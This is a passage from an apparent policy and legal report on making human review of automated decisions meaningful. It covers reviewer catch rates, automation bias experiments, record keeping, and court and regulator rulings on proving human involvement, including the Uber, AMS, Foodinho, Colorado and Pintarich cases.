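*EduPanel* (2026) measured both rates by planting errors in the output of an AI system that assesses teaching videos. Experts checking the output caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7. They caught 51 per cent of the errors in which the AI reported something that wasn't there, but 40 per cent of those in which it missed something. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but even experts asked to verify the output missed more than half the errors.

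*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy alone can hide a difference in reviewers' criterion for overturning a flag. Suppose one team of reviewers overturns 360 of the 600 wrong flags and 60 of the 400 right ones, while another overturns 480 of the wrong flags and 180 of the right ones. Both teams decide 700 of the 1,000 cases correctly. The first team wrongly leaves 240 people without money and the second leaves 120, but the second also pays three times as many incorrect claims.

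Which team is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both are equally bad, a reviewer should overturn any flag that is more likely to be wrong than right. If wrongly cutting a benefit is three times as bad as wrongly paying one, the reviewer should uphold a flag only when at least 75 per cent sure that it is right. The office should set this threshold openly, since reviewers will otherwise each choose their own.

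Some changes help reviewers detect errors without making them more or less willing to disagree. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that helps people check requests for judgment against defendants who have not responded. In cases with major errors to look for, users with the tool rejected 9 percentage points more of the invalid requests and accepted 9 points more of the valid ones. If they had only become stricter, they would have accepted fewer valid requests. Their review time also fell by over 25 per cent.

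### Record a judgement before showing the flag

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer also helps show why they miss its errors. Suppose that in the 40 test files with a wrong flag, reviewers first judge 24 claims correctly, but stick to that judgement in only 4 after seeing the flag. They gave up 20 right answers, so they are deferring too much to the machine. If they had judged only 5 claims correctly at first, the office should look instead at the time and evidence they get.

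Researchers define relative self-reliance as the share of initially right judgements that people keep after wrong advice. Here it is 4 out of 24, or 17 per cent. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong judgements that people change after right advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that a case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start cannot show whether the person relied on the AI.

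Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. They list cognitive forcing, which includes having people decide before they see the AI's answer, among the measures that helped. Common kinds of explanation had no effect. But 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people. Reviewers may also dislike having to decide first. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this requirement reduced over-reliance, but that people preferred and trusted the other designs.

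Reviewers who make a first judgement before seeing the machine's answer can still be swayed by it. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* estimated the share of tumour cells in an image before they saw the AI's figure. Their final estimates still moved towards that figure, whether it was better or worse than their own, and the effect appeared stronger under time pressure. They gave their own first estimate only slightly more weight than the AI's. Asking for a first judgement is therefore unlikely to help the benefits office much if reviewers still have 6 minutes.

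*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) sets out a procedure the office could adapt. The accountant records a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level before the screen shows the AI's answer. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or makes people stick to their own mistakes. Measuring both kinds of reliance would show which happens in the office.

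### Require reasons for agreeing too

If reviewers must give a written reason only when they disagree with the model, agreeing is less work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this kind of extra work on 2,784 people who checked emissions figures that AI had supposedly taken from company reports. When participants had to enter the correct figure after rejecting a wrong one, they made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance best, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts.

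A simple model in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) shows how extra work can lead reviewers to defer to an AI. A reviewer who weighs the effort of solving a case independently (λ) against the reward for a right answer (γ) and the penalty for a wrong one (β) accepts the AI's answer unless they would be more accurate than the AI by more than λ ÷ (γ + β). If the effort is worth €5 to the reviewer and the reward and penalty add up to €25, the reviewer defers even when they would be right up to 20 percentage points more often than the AI. The reward and penalty are the reviewer's own, so a claimant's possible loss of €300 affects the decision only if the reviewer cares about it or has to answer for it.

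Reviewers who have to give reasons for both answers could still paste in "flag confirmed after review" every time, so each reason should name the document and page that support it. The office could test this rule by copying the design of *Think Before You Accept* (2026), which randomly assigned 129 students either to write a short reason for every AI suggestion they accepted or rejected, or to choose without giving a reason.

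### Add a second reviewer and rotate the work

The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check each decision with legal or other serious effects. It also recommends that the organisation record how often the reviewers disagree and have a procedure for breaking ties.

The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on how the office settles disagreements. If two reviewers each catch 10 per cent of errors independently and either can overturn a flag, together they catch 19 per cent, but wrongful overrides also rise from 2.5 to about 5 per cent. If both must agree to overturn a flag, adding the second reviewer makes the review much worse, because the catch rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent.

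Reviewers who see the same flag are also likely to miss the same errors, so the real gain is probably smaller than 9 points. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people can overstate quality when the same AI suggestion has influenced them all. The second reviewer should therefore see neither the flag nor the first decision. Workshop participants in the study by Faas and colleagues wanted to discuss their work with other reviewers, which is reasonable if both record their decisions first. A second full review takes another 45 minutes, so the office should probably reserve it for flags that would stop someone's entire benefit.

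The evidence for rotation is weaker. The EDPS suggests moving staff between tasks so that they don't get used to approving outputs, but its checklist gives no figures on how much this helps. Reviewers who move too often may never learn how the model tends to fail. A sensible compromise would be to have them decide claims without the model for part of each month. The EDPS separately recommends testing staff this way from time to time, which would show whether they can still do the job alone.

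Regular audits of upheld flags may change reviewers' behaviour as well as measure it, since reviewers would know that someone might check their work as closely when they agree with a flag as when they disagree. The office should tell them that it runs audits and hidden tests, and use the results to fix the process. The EDPS asks organisations to look for the root cause of a failure rather than a scapegoat.

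### When people disagree about the right answer

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which outputs are wrong. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), clinicians judged individual decisions by medical AI. Their agreement on whether a decision contained an error had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. On whether the decision was unacceptable, kappa was only 0.04.

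The number of errors found depends as much on the review standard as on the judges. *One note in three* (2026) examined software that writes up medical consultations. The share of notes judged faulty rose from 28 to 97 per cent when only the review standard changed. A catch rate should therefore always be reported with the rule for what counted as an error.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes a similar problem with fairness. A company that sells hiring software may set its own minimum selection rates for minority groups, and it is unclear whether an employer's reviewers have to accept those rates as the right answer.

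The benefits office can avoid part of the problem by testing reviewers on questions of fact, such as whether a deposit was a loan. But files with settled answers are probably easier than average, so the measured catch rate will tend to be too high. For questions of judgement, such as whether two people live as a couple, the office can give the same file to several reviewers, measure how often they agree, and check whether they considered the relevant evidence. For a prediction of future fraud, it can plant a wrong input and see whether reviewers notice, but it has no way to test whether they recognise a wrong prediction.

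### Why an override quota would backfire

A quota for overrides can introduce mistakes. Managers who see reviewers override 5 per cent of decisions may want to require 15 per cent. If the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time and reviewers meet the quota by changing another 100 outputs at random, about 95 of those changes will be mistakes.

People make bad overrides to look independent. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who had reason to worry about how relying on AI made them look followed its advice 4.5 percentage points less often than other participants. They knew the advice was 85 per cent accurate, but the answers they replaced it with were right only about 25 per cent of the time. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports that workers also followed AI less, and gained less accuracy from it, when a human-resources evaluator could see how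 much they relied on it. Neither experiment set a quota, but a quota would create similar pressure.

If the office wants a target, it should set one for the catch rate and a limit on the wrongful-override rate, and measure both with test cases.

### Split the results by group

In the earlier example, reviewers cleared half the wrong flags on people born in the country but only a fifth of those on people born abroad. The office would need about 40 wrong flags for each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap that wide, and about 200 for each to detect a gap between clearance rates of 10 and 20 per cent. Splitting the original 40 test cases would give two groups of 20, too few to detect either gap reliably.

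To make the comparison fairer, the office can make two copies of a wrongly flagged claim that differ only in the claimant's name and place of birth, and give each to a different reviewer. If reviewers overturn the flag more often in one version across many pairs, the other facts in the file cannot explain the difference.

The office should also compare how much effort reviewers put into decisions with different outcomes. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who weigh a successful candidate's score, profile and answers but reject another candidate with a click because of a low score.

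### Keep records that someone else can check

According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they assessed its outputs. An office can't produce such a report from a log that contains only names and approvals.

| Record | What it shows |
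|---|---|
| Model version, inputs and output | Whether the output was wrong, and whether an update changed the error rate |
| Reviewer's judgement before seeing the flag | How often reviewers give up a right answer |
| Documents opened, calls made and time spent | What the reviewer could have known |
| Final decision, with reasons for upholding as well as overturning | The override rate, and whether reviewers paste in stock phrases |
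| Complaints, requests for review and their results | Errors that the review missed, among people who complained |
| Test plan, answer key, standard and results by group | The catch rate and wrongful-override rate, and how far to trust them |

British guidance includes several of these. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) recommends a record of how the person reviewed the decision and an audit trail of the key decision points. The audit toolkit adds a log of overrides with reasons, and a way to review decisions again if a reviewer proves unreliable. The log has to link each decision to a reviewer to make this second review possible, so the office should also limit who can see it.

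Organisations should act on the records. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* tells them to deal at once with the causes of serious or frequent mistakes and, if necessary, suspend the system. The EDPS goes further and advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. The benefits office's reviewers catch only 10 per cent of the 600 wrong flags each month, so the office wrongly cuts or stops the benefits of the other 540 people. It should stop acting on the flags until it has fixed the model or the review.

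## Prove that a person decided in data-protection and consumer cases

Even an organisation whose reviewers do good work may have to prove that they took part in a decision. The person who lost a loan or an account usually has only a letter or a message on a phone, while the organisation has the logs, the staff and the process manual. Judges and regulators have had to decide how much of this evidence the organisation must produce before they accept that a person was involved.

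Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies with the regulation's main principles, including lawful processing. The article does not specify what counts as proof. The most useful guidance comes from a dispute in Amsterdam between drivers and two ride-hailing companies.

### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam courts

Drivers represented by the App Drivers and Couriers Union brought three linked claims against Uber and Ola Cabs over software that the companies used to manage, fine and dismiss them. They wanted their personal data and an explanation of how the software had produced its results. Their right to the explanation depended largely on whether the decisions were solely automated.

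Uber told several drivers that it had closed their accounts for fraud. It argued that software only produced the first signal, and that one or more members of its Risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this argument and held that the closures were not solely automated. It also thought that the temporary block after a fraud signal was too short to affect a driver significantly.

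In Ola's case, however, the same court held that the company had made solely automated decisions. Its system deducted money from drivers' pay for trips it classed as invalid, and no employee looked at the deductions.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on Uber's human review, finding that Uber had not shown the Risk team's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The account closures therefore counted as solely automated and the drivers were entitled to an explanation, as Jacob Turner writes for Fountain Court Chambers, a London set of barristers. Turner had advised the drivers' lawyer, but a separate summary of the judgment describes the same failure of proof.

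Both companies also wanted to keep their fraud-detection methods secret so that drivers could not get around them. The Court of Appeal ruled that complete secrecy was disproportionate to the harm that unexplained dismissals and penalties do to workers. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about trade secrets two years later in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not complied with the Court of Appeal's ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

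### What Uber did not show

According to the summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, part of a collection of rulings on platform work, Uber had no personal contact with the drivers before closing their accounts and never heard their side. The court had no examples of the Risk team contacting a driver after the first warning and temporary block and then deciding the case on the basis of that conversation, and no figures for how often this happened.

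Both courts heard much the same account of the process in Kraków. The district court accepted a plausible description as enough, but the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the process was followed in actual cases. The Court of Appeal's approach seems better, because a company can describe a careful review that nobody carries out.

Uber lost because it failed to prove that the Kraków team's review was more than a formality. The judgment should not be read as a finding that the team did nothing. The team may have examined every trip in detail but kept no record that a court could use.

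A reviewer does not always have to speak to the person. Suppose software blocks a driver for taking a 9-kilometre route instead of a 6-kilometre one. A reviewer could open the map, see that a bridge was closed, and lift the block without calling anyone. But if the map shows no closure, the driver may still know about an accident or a passenger who asked for a detour. A call gives the reviewer information the software never had, and it leaves evidence of the reviewer's work. Uber could not point to any calls or other evidence of independent work.

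A fairly small set of documents might have changed the result. Uber could have reported, to use invented figures, that the team received 400 fraud signals in a quarter, contacted 150 drivers and restored 60 accounts, and attached a dozen anonymised files showing what the reviewers looked at. This would have been evidence that reviewers could change an outcome and sometimes did, though it would not have proved that the other 340 decisions were right.

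### The €825 million fine

Uber's treatment of drivers in France also led to a much larger case. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human-rights group, complained to the French data-protection authority (CNIL) for a group of drivers that grew to 171. The Dutch data-protection authority (AP) handled the complaint because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

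In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 for making automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about those decisions. The fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR so far. Toby Sterling first reported it for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

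The AP objected to two groups of deactivations. Uber temporarily suspended drivers whom its systems flagged for suspected fraud, for example for apparently taking unnecessary detours or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and closed some of their accounts permanently. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP treated all of these as automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". A blocked driver cannot take rides or earn money through the app, so the AP considered the effect significant even when the block was temporary. This is hard to reconcile with the district court's view in 2021, and it matters to any organisation that suspends people before reviewing their cases.

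Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not permanently close those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated any permanent deactivations. The AP's finding on low ratings contradicts the last claim.

The reference to policies is weak evidence. A policy sets out what employees should do, and the spokesperson described Uber's policies in the present tense, while the AP was examining events from four to eight years earlier. Uber's logs for those years should show whether an employee opened a driver's file before the account closed. If they don't show that one did, Uber has the same problem it had in 2023.

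Uber also pointed out that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but that figure leaves out drivers deactivated in other years and everyone Uber suspended temporarily. The AP said it had calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, so a small number of victims would not by itself make the fine small.

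The decision does not settle how good a review must be. The AP concluded that nobody took part, so it did not need to ask whether a reviewer had enough time or information. A platform whose staff look at each case for ten seconds cannot tell from this decision whether that is enough, though the 2023 judgment suggests it may not be.

That could change on appeal. If the judges accept that employees did take part in some of the permanent deactivations, they will have to consider what those employees did. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026) reports that Uber has appealed and stopped the practices. No court has given a final ruling. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

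### The Austrian jobseeker scores

An organisation may also have to prove human involvement before its system has handled many cases. This happened to the Austrian public employment service, the AMS, which built a statistical model to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. The model used facts such as age, gender, education and previous employment to place each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects. The group was meant to guide what support the person received, but an adviser could change the group.

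In August 2020 the Austrian data-protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021 unless the AMS obtained a proper legal basis. The authority was not persuaded that advisers made the decisions covered by the rules on automated decision-making, because advisers might routinely adopt the group the system computed. The AMS pointed to its instructions, which told advisers to consider each person's circumstances and gave them the final say. In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS and lifted the ban.

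The authority took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court, which ruled on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the judgment in SCHUFA, and followed the same reasoning. Calculating someone's prospects could already be an automated decision if advisers drew strongly on the result, even though they had the right to make the final decision. The lower court had not established how strongly advisers drew on it, so the Supreme Administrative Court set its judgment aside and sent the case back.

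That ruling is useful mainly because it did not accept instructions and a button for changing the group as sufficient. These show that advisers could depart from the score, but someone has to observe advisers at work to learn how far the score determines the group. The AMS could have run a pilot before the score affected anyone's support, giving the same files to advisers with and without the score, as suggested earlier for lenders, and comparing the groups they chose.

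The Supreme Administrative Court found that nobody had properly established whether advisers would defer to the model, but it did not find that they had deferred to it.

### Foodinho

The Italian data-protection authority has twice fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo. In 2021 it fined Foodinho €2.6 million, partly because Foodinho scored its riders and gave those with higher scores first choice of working hours. Riders had no adequate way to reach a person who could reconsider a result, or to give their own view and contest it. The authority ordered Foodinho to provide these safeguards.

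The second investigation followed a rider's death in a road accident in Florence in October 2022. After he died, the company's system sent him a message saying it had deactivated his account. In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million, finding among other things that it still assigned orders and scored riders automatically without the safeguards that Article 22(3) requires.

Foodinho's lack of safeguards was easier to prove than a token review would have been. An investigator can ask riders how they would reach a person, then try that route. Proving that a reviewer only signs off on the machine's decisions takes internal evidence. A message like the one in Florence is an exception, because nobody who had looked at the case would have sent it. One such message can rebut a claim that a person reviews every case, though we can learn very little from it about how often review is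 skipped.

### Colorado's presumption

Judges in Europe have had to work out case by case when to believe an organisation that says a person made the decision. Colorado's attorney general has written a presumption into the state's rules on automated decisions, adopted on 19 November 2026. Under the rules, as quoted by Staney, who writes a newsletter on recruiting, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the organisation reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process".

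If a recruiter saw the score, Colorado law presumes that it affected the decision. The Act then covers the decision, so a rejected applicant must receive an explanation and may ask for a human review. The presumption does not establish that the employer discriminated or did anything else wrong.

The attorney general's August draft offered two alternative standards for when an output matters too little to count, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog. Under the first, the output could have only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact. Under the second, the output could not be a substantial factor and had to play a significantly smaller role than the other information the decision-maker had analysed. The firm expected businesses to find the second standard easier to meet.

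The October interim draft adopted the second standard but added a broad presumption that an output had influenced the decision if the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw objected that this "conflates correlation with causation", since the presumption would cover a trained reviewer who reaches the tool's conclusion on independent grounds. The Chamber thought this would penalise accuracy and reduce the incentive to have people review anything.

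The first half of the objection is right. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge agreed with the formula 70 per cent of the time without seeing it, so agreement is poor evidence of influence. The Chamber wanted the attorney general to drop the trigger and ask directly whether the decision-maker had authority, understood the subject and reviewed other information independently. But without a presumption, the state might have to prove that a manager did not think independently, using records that only the employer would have and may not have kept.

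The adopted trigger, as Staney quotes it, depends on whether the organisation reviewed the output and does not mention agreement. The presumption therefore also covers a manager who read the score and rejected it. That manager can use the disagreement to rebut the presumption, and a manager who agreed with the score can use other evidence to do so.

### How an employer can rebut it

Staney gives the kinds of evidence that count. The employer can show that the person deciding

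- made "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT being the rules' abbreviation for automated decision-making technology)
- had the time reasonably necessary to do this
- had the authority to conduct their own review
- had expertise in the subject
- made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

Authority and expertise are the easiest to document but prove the least, because they show only that a manager could have judged the candidate independently. Proving that the manager did so requires evidence of the analysis. The law firm Fisher Phillips, quoted by Staney, warns that "a human made the final call" is not a rebuttal by itself.

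The time requirement makes an employer's own workload figures relevant. Suppose a company's timing study shows that experienced recruiters need 20 minutes to assess an application, but its recruiters have 3 minutes for each. The company will struggle to prove that they had the time reasonably necessary, and the study will be the best evidence against it. An employer might avoid doing such a study for this reason, but it would then have nothing to support its claim that 3 minutes are enough, and under a presumption, missing evidence counts against the employer.

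If a manager rejects a candidate whom the tool recommended, the recommendation can hardly explain the rejection, so the rejection is strong evidence that a person made that decision. It is less clear how much it helps an employer to show that the manager departed from the score for other candidates. This suggests that the manager felt free to disagree, but not that she did any independent work on the complainant's case. Giving such departures too much weight would also encourage employers to arrange a few, with the same bad effects as an override quota.

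According to Crenshaw, the October draft recognised one more ground, a hard cut-off that the employer applies consistently. This makes sense if the cut-off is a factual requirement that people chose in advance, such as a nursing licence. It would make little sense for a minimum AI score, because applying that minimum to everyone makes the score decisive, as in SCHUFA.

### The rules' hiring example

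Rule 6.3 gives the example of a hiring manager who reads work samples and conducts interviews, but also sees the score that an AI tool has given each candidate. The output "is still presumed to have had a Material Influence", because the manager saw it while deciding. The employer can probably rebut the presumption if it "can provide evidence of the review". If the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

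To see what the evidence might be, suppose there are 12 candidates, and the manager spends 20 minutes on each work sample and 40 minutes on each interview, or 12 hours in all. She hires the candidate the tool ranked fourth. Ana, whom the tool ranked eleventh, asks why she was rejected.

Hiring the fourth-ranked candidate shows that the manager did not simply follow the list. It is weaker evidence in Ana's case, because the manager's decision there matched the tool's low ranking. For her, the employer needs the manager's dated notes on the work sample, the interview record and a reason based on them, such as that Ana's sample did not handle a case the job involves every day. Calendar entries would support the 40 minutes. The employer can show expertise and authority if the manager has done the job herself and can depart from the ranking without asking permission.

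If she did all this but wrote nothing down, the employer is in the same position as Uber. Her 12 hours of work may have been excellent, but the employer's rebuttal depends on evidence that she did it.

The employer would have better evidence if the manager recorded her assessment of Ana's work sample before seeing Ana's score of 41. A manager who sees the score first may look for faults in the sample, and her notes will then appear independent when they are not. If the manager made her decision final before looking at the score, the presumption might not arise at all, because nobody reviewed the output before or during the decision. That reasoning would not apply if she could still change her mind after seeing the score, because the decision would still be open.

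The example also leaves out how the 12 candidates reached the manager. If the tool chose them from 400 applicants, the notes don't show that a person decided to reject the other 388. An employer needs separate evidence for that step, and won't have any if no person looked at those applications.

Colorado employers have reason to start keeping such records before the rules are enforced, because an employer cannot later create a contemporaneous record of a decision it made in January. Staney notes that the rules are adopted but not yet final, and that a court order in xAI's lawsuit suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

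California's rules, which start on the same day, require somewhat different evidence. Under the test of human involvement that Zweifel-Keegan describes, the person must, among other things, know how to interpret the output, so Ana's employer would want to add a record that the manager had learned what a score of 41 means. The employer would not have to show that the score had less influence than the interview.

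### Evidence in order of strength

No court or regulator has published a ranking of evidence, but the cases suggest one. It runs here from the weakest to the strongest.

1. **Job descriptions and policies** show that a reviewer was allowed to disagree. Uber's public reply to the 2026 fine is of this kind, and so were the AMS's instructions to its advisers.
2. **Training records and qualifications** show that the reviewer was capable of forming a judgement. They are necessary under most of these laws, but a trained reviewer can still sign without reading.
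3. **Accounts of the process written after a complaint** describe what the organisation believes or hopes its staff do. One such account persuaded the district court in 2021 and failed on appeal.
4. **Totals** give the number of cases, staff hours, calls and changed outcomes. The Court of Appeal noticed that it had no figures of this sort. Totals can rule out a real review if the hours are far too few, but good totals may hide a group of people whose cases nobody read.
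5. **Hidden tests and repeat audits** show how often reviewers correct wrong outputs. They are the best evidence about the process as a whole, though they cannot prove what happened to one driver.
6. **Records made while the reviewer worked on the case** show what that person read, whom they asked and why they reached their result.

A good case record can be short. For the driver who took the long route, it might read: "14:05, opened GPS trace and road notices. 14:12, phoned driver, who reported a closed bridge. City notice confirms closure from 13:00 to 17:00. 14:20, block lifted." Someone else can check each statement against the phone log and the city's website, which they couldn't do if the record said only "Reviewed and confirmed."

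The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* contains a useful template, although the attorney general wrote it for reviews after a complaint and has since replaced that draft. An organisation would have kept a record of the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the primary evidence available, and whether the reviewer could see the tool's limitations and main factors. It would also have kept the result and a written justification. The reasons given to the person would have had to be specific to the evidence, not just a description of the tool's general logic.

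The same draft less sensibly treated a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review had been meaningful. A reversal shows that the reviewer had the power to change the result, but not that they examined the case. A reviewer who reverses decisions at random conducts a worse review than one who upholds a correct decision after an hour's work.

How much the files prove also depends on who picks them. An organisation that submits ten excellent files out of 10,000 may have looked for the ten best. Ten good files are more convincing if the regulator draws them at random, although a fair number of the others could still be bad. An organisation could prepare for this by having an outsider draw 30 files each quarter and checking whether it could defend every one.

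### Who has to prove it

The party with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is missing or inconclusive, as it often is when a company says that an employee looked at a file several years ago.

| Dispute | Who has to show what |
|---|---|
| A person sues under the GDPR | The person shows a decision with a significant effect. The organisation has to support its claim that someone took a real part in it. |
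| An authority imposes a GDPR fine | The authority has to establish the breach. The organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance when the authority investigates. |
| Colorado, whether the Act covers a decision | Once it is clear that the organisation reviewed an output about the person, the organisation has to rebut the presumption of influence. |
| Colorado, refusal of a human review | Under the August draft, the organisation has to show with specific evidence that a review is not commercially reasonable. |
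| California, whether the rules apply | The rules contain no presumption like Colorado's, but a business that relies on human involvement needs evidence for each part of the test. |

The first two rows help explain why the same company can face different standards. In 2023 the drivers did not have to show what happened in Kraków, because Uber's failure to support its account was enough. In the appeal against the fine, Uber can argue that an authority must prove the absence of human intervention before punishing a company for it. The AP can reply that only Uber could have produced the records and that the GDPR required it to be able to do so. How the judges divide this burden may matter beyond Uber, since authorities will seldom have direct evidence of what an employee did not do.

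British organisations have much the same duty to demonstrate compliance as those in the EU, because the UK GDPR kept the accountability principle. An employer that says its recruiters were meaningfully involved should expect the ICO to ask for evidence.

Colorado's August draft made it even harder to refuse a review when the harm was severe and irreversible, such as the loss of housing. It presumed that a review was commercially reasonable unless the organisation could show that the review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the result. A landlord would not have met that test by showing only that reviews were expensive.

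How long an organisation keeps its records therefore matters. The AP's decision on Uber came in August 2026 and covered events going back to 2018. A company that deletes its reviewers' notes after two years may be complying with its own privacy policy, but it would have no notes left as evidence for most of that period. But the GDPR does not allow it to keep everything forever. It could delete data that nobody needs, such as a driver's full location history, and keep the short case record and its supporting evidence until the time for complaints and lawsuits has passed.

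## Prove that an official decided in administrative and constitutional cases

Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not prove that its staff had done any real work on the drivers' cases. A tax office or visa officer is usually in a stronger position, because courts presume that public officials did their job unless someone shows otherwise. Judges developed the rules on this in disputes over dock workers and gravel pits, long before machine learning.

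### What the law expects of an official

When a statute gives a power to a particular official or body, nobody else may use it without legal authority. Lawyers call this the rule against delegation. (In the United States, "non-delegation" usually means a limit on Congress handing its lawmaking power to agencies.) In the English case *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), only a local board could suspend dock workers, but it had left suspensions to the port manager. The Court of Appeal held that the suspensions had no legal effect.

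Ministers can't sign everything themselves, so since *Carltona* (1943) English courts have treated a civil servant's decision as the minister's own. This reasoning probably doesn't cover software, but a statute can authorize a computer to decide. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets computers make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for their operation. A British claimant therefore can't win under the rule against delegation just by proving that no person decided.

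Officials must also keep an open mind. They "fetter" their discretion if they follow a rule, or someone else's view, without considering whether to decide the case differently. In *Lavender* (1970), the British housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because the agriculture minister objected. The housing minister's policy was to refuse whenever that happened, so the High Court found that the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that belonged to the housing minister. Officials may still have a policy. In *British Oxygen*, decided the same year, the House of Lords let a ministry refuse grants for any item costing less than £25, because it had been willing to listen to a company with something new to say.

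A benefits office that cuts payments whenever the score exceeds 0.75, without exception, appears to fetter its discretion much as the housing minister did. Fettering is harder to prove if caseworkers may depart from the score but never do, because their habit, unlike the minister's written policy, may leave no document for a claimant to show the judge.

Officials also have to find out enough to decide sensibly, which in Britain is called the Tameside duty and is discussed below. Whether they must give reasons depends on the country. Canada's Supreme Court has required reasons for some important decisions since 1999. English and Australian judges have recognised no general duty to give reasons, though statutes often require them.

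### Pintarich and the unread letter

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) is the best-known ruling on whether a decision must involve a human mind. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The officer handling the request, Ian Celantano, spoke to Pintarich by phone and noted that he must pay the tax in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing to show his bank.

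Celantano entered some details into a computer template, which generated a letter that he did not read before it went out. In the letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. The bank relied on this letter when it lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on time. The office then told him that it was still considering the interest. It refused to waive most of the interest, and in 2016 agreed to a partial waiver.

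Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest and could not reverse that decision. All three appeal judges thought his reading of the letter was the natural one, but two of them ruled against him. In their view, a decision to waive interest needed "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act expressing it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest and wrongly believed that he lacked authority to waive so much. The majority conceded that people might see the result as unfair but expected such cases to be rare.

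Justice Kerr, dissenting, compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it unread. Nobody would deny that such an official had made a decision. Kerr would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal work and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He warned that the majority's test might soon be out of date because agencies already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and he doubted that cases like this would stay rare.

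The majority took its test from *Semunigus*, an earlier refugee case, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains. That case was about when a decision became final. Nobody doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the decision, so Kerr had some reason to call the precedent a poor guide. But in October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018), a professional body.

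Here, the rule that decisions need human thought protected the agency from the consequences of its own template, and the taxpayer lost a favourable outcome. In theory, the rule could also help claimants. If a caseworker sends out a generated refusal without considering the claim, the refusal is not a decision, and the claimant can insist on a real one. But this would be hard to prove. The evidence of what Celantano was thinking came from Celantano and his notes, and the tax office was keen to use it. A claimant would have to prove that a caseworker had not considered the claim, and the caseworker would have every reason to say otherwise.

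Kerr's approach seems better. Under it, a person could rely on an official letter, and could still challenge a refusal that nobody had thought about, on the ground that the decision was badly made. The ruling may also have limited reach, because another taxpayer might win with arguments that Pintarich raised too late, based on contract and on his reliance on the letter.

### Why courts presume that officials did their job

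Two US Supreme Court rulings in one dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards show how hard it can be to prove that an official did not decide. Traders there complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their maximum fees without hearing or reading the evidence. In 1936 the Court held that this would be unlawful if true, because "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could sift the evidence, but the Secretary had to consider it.

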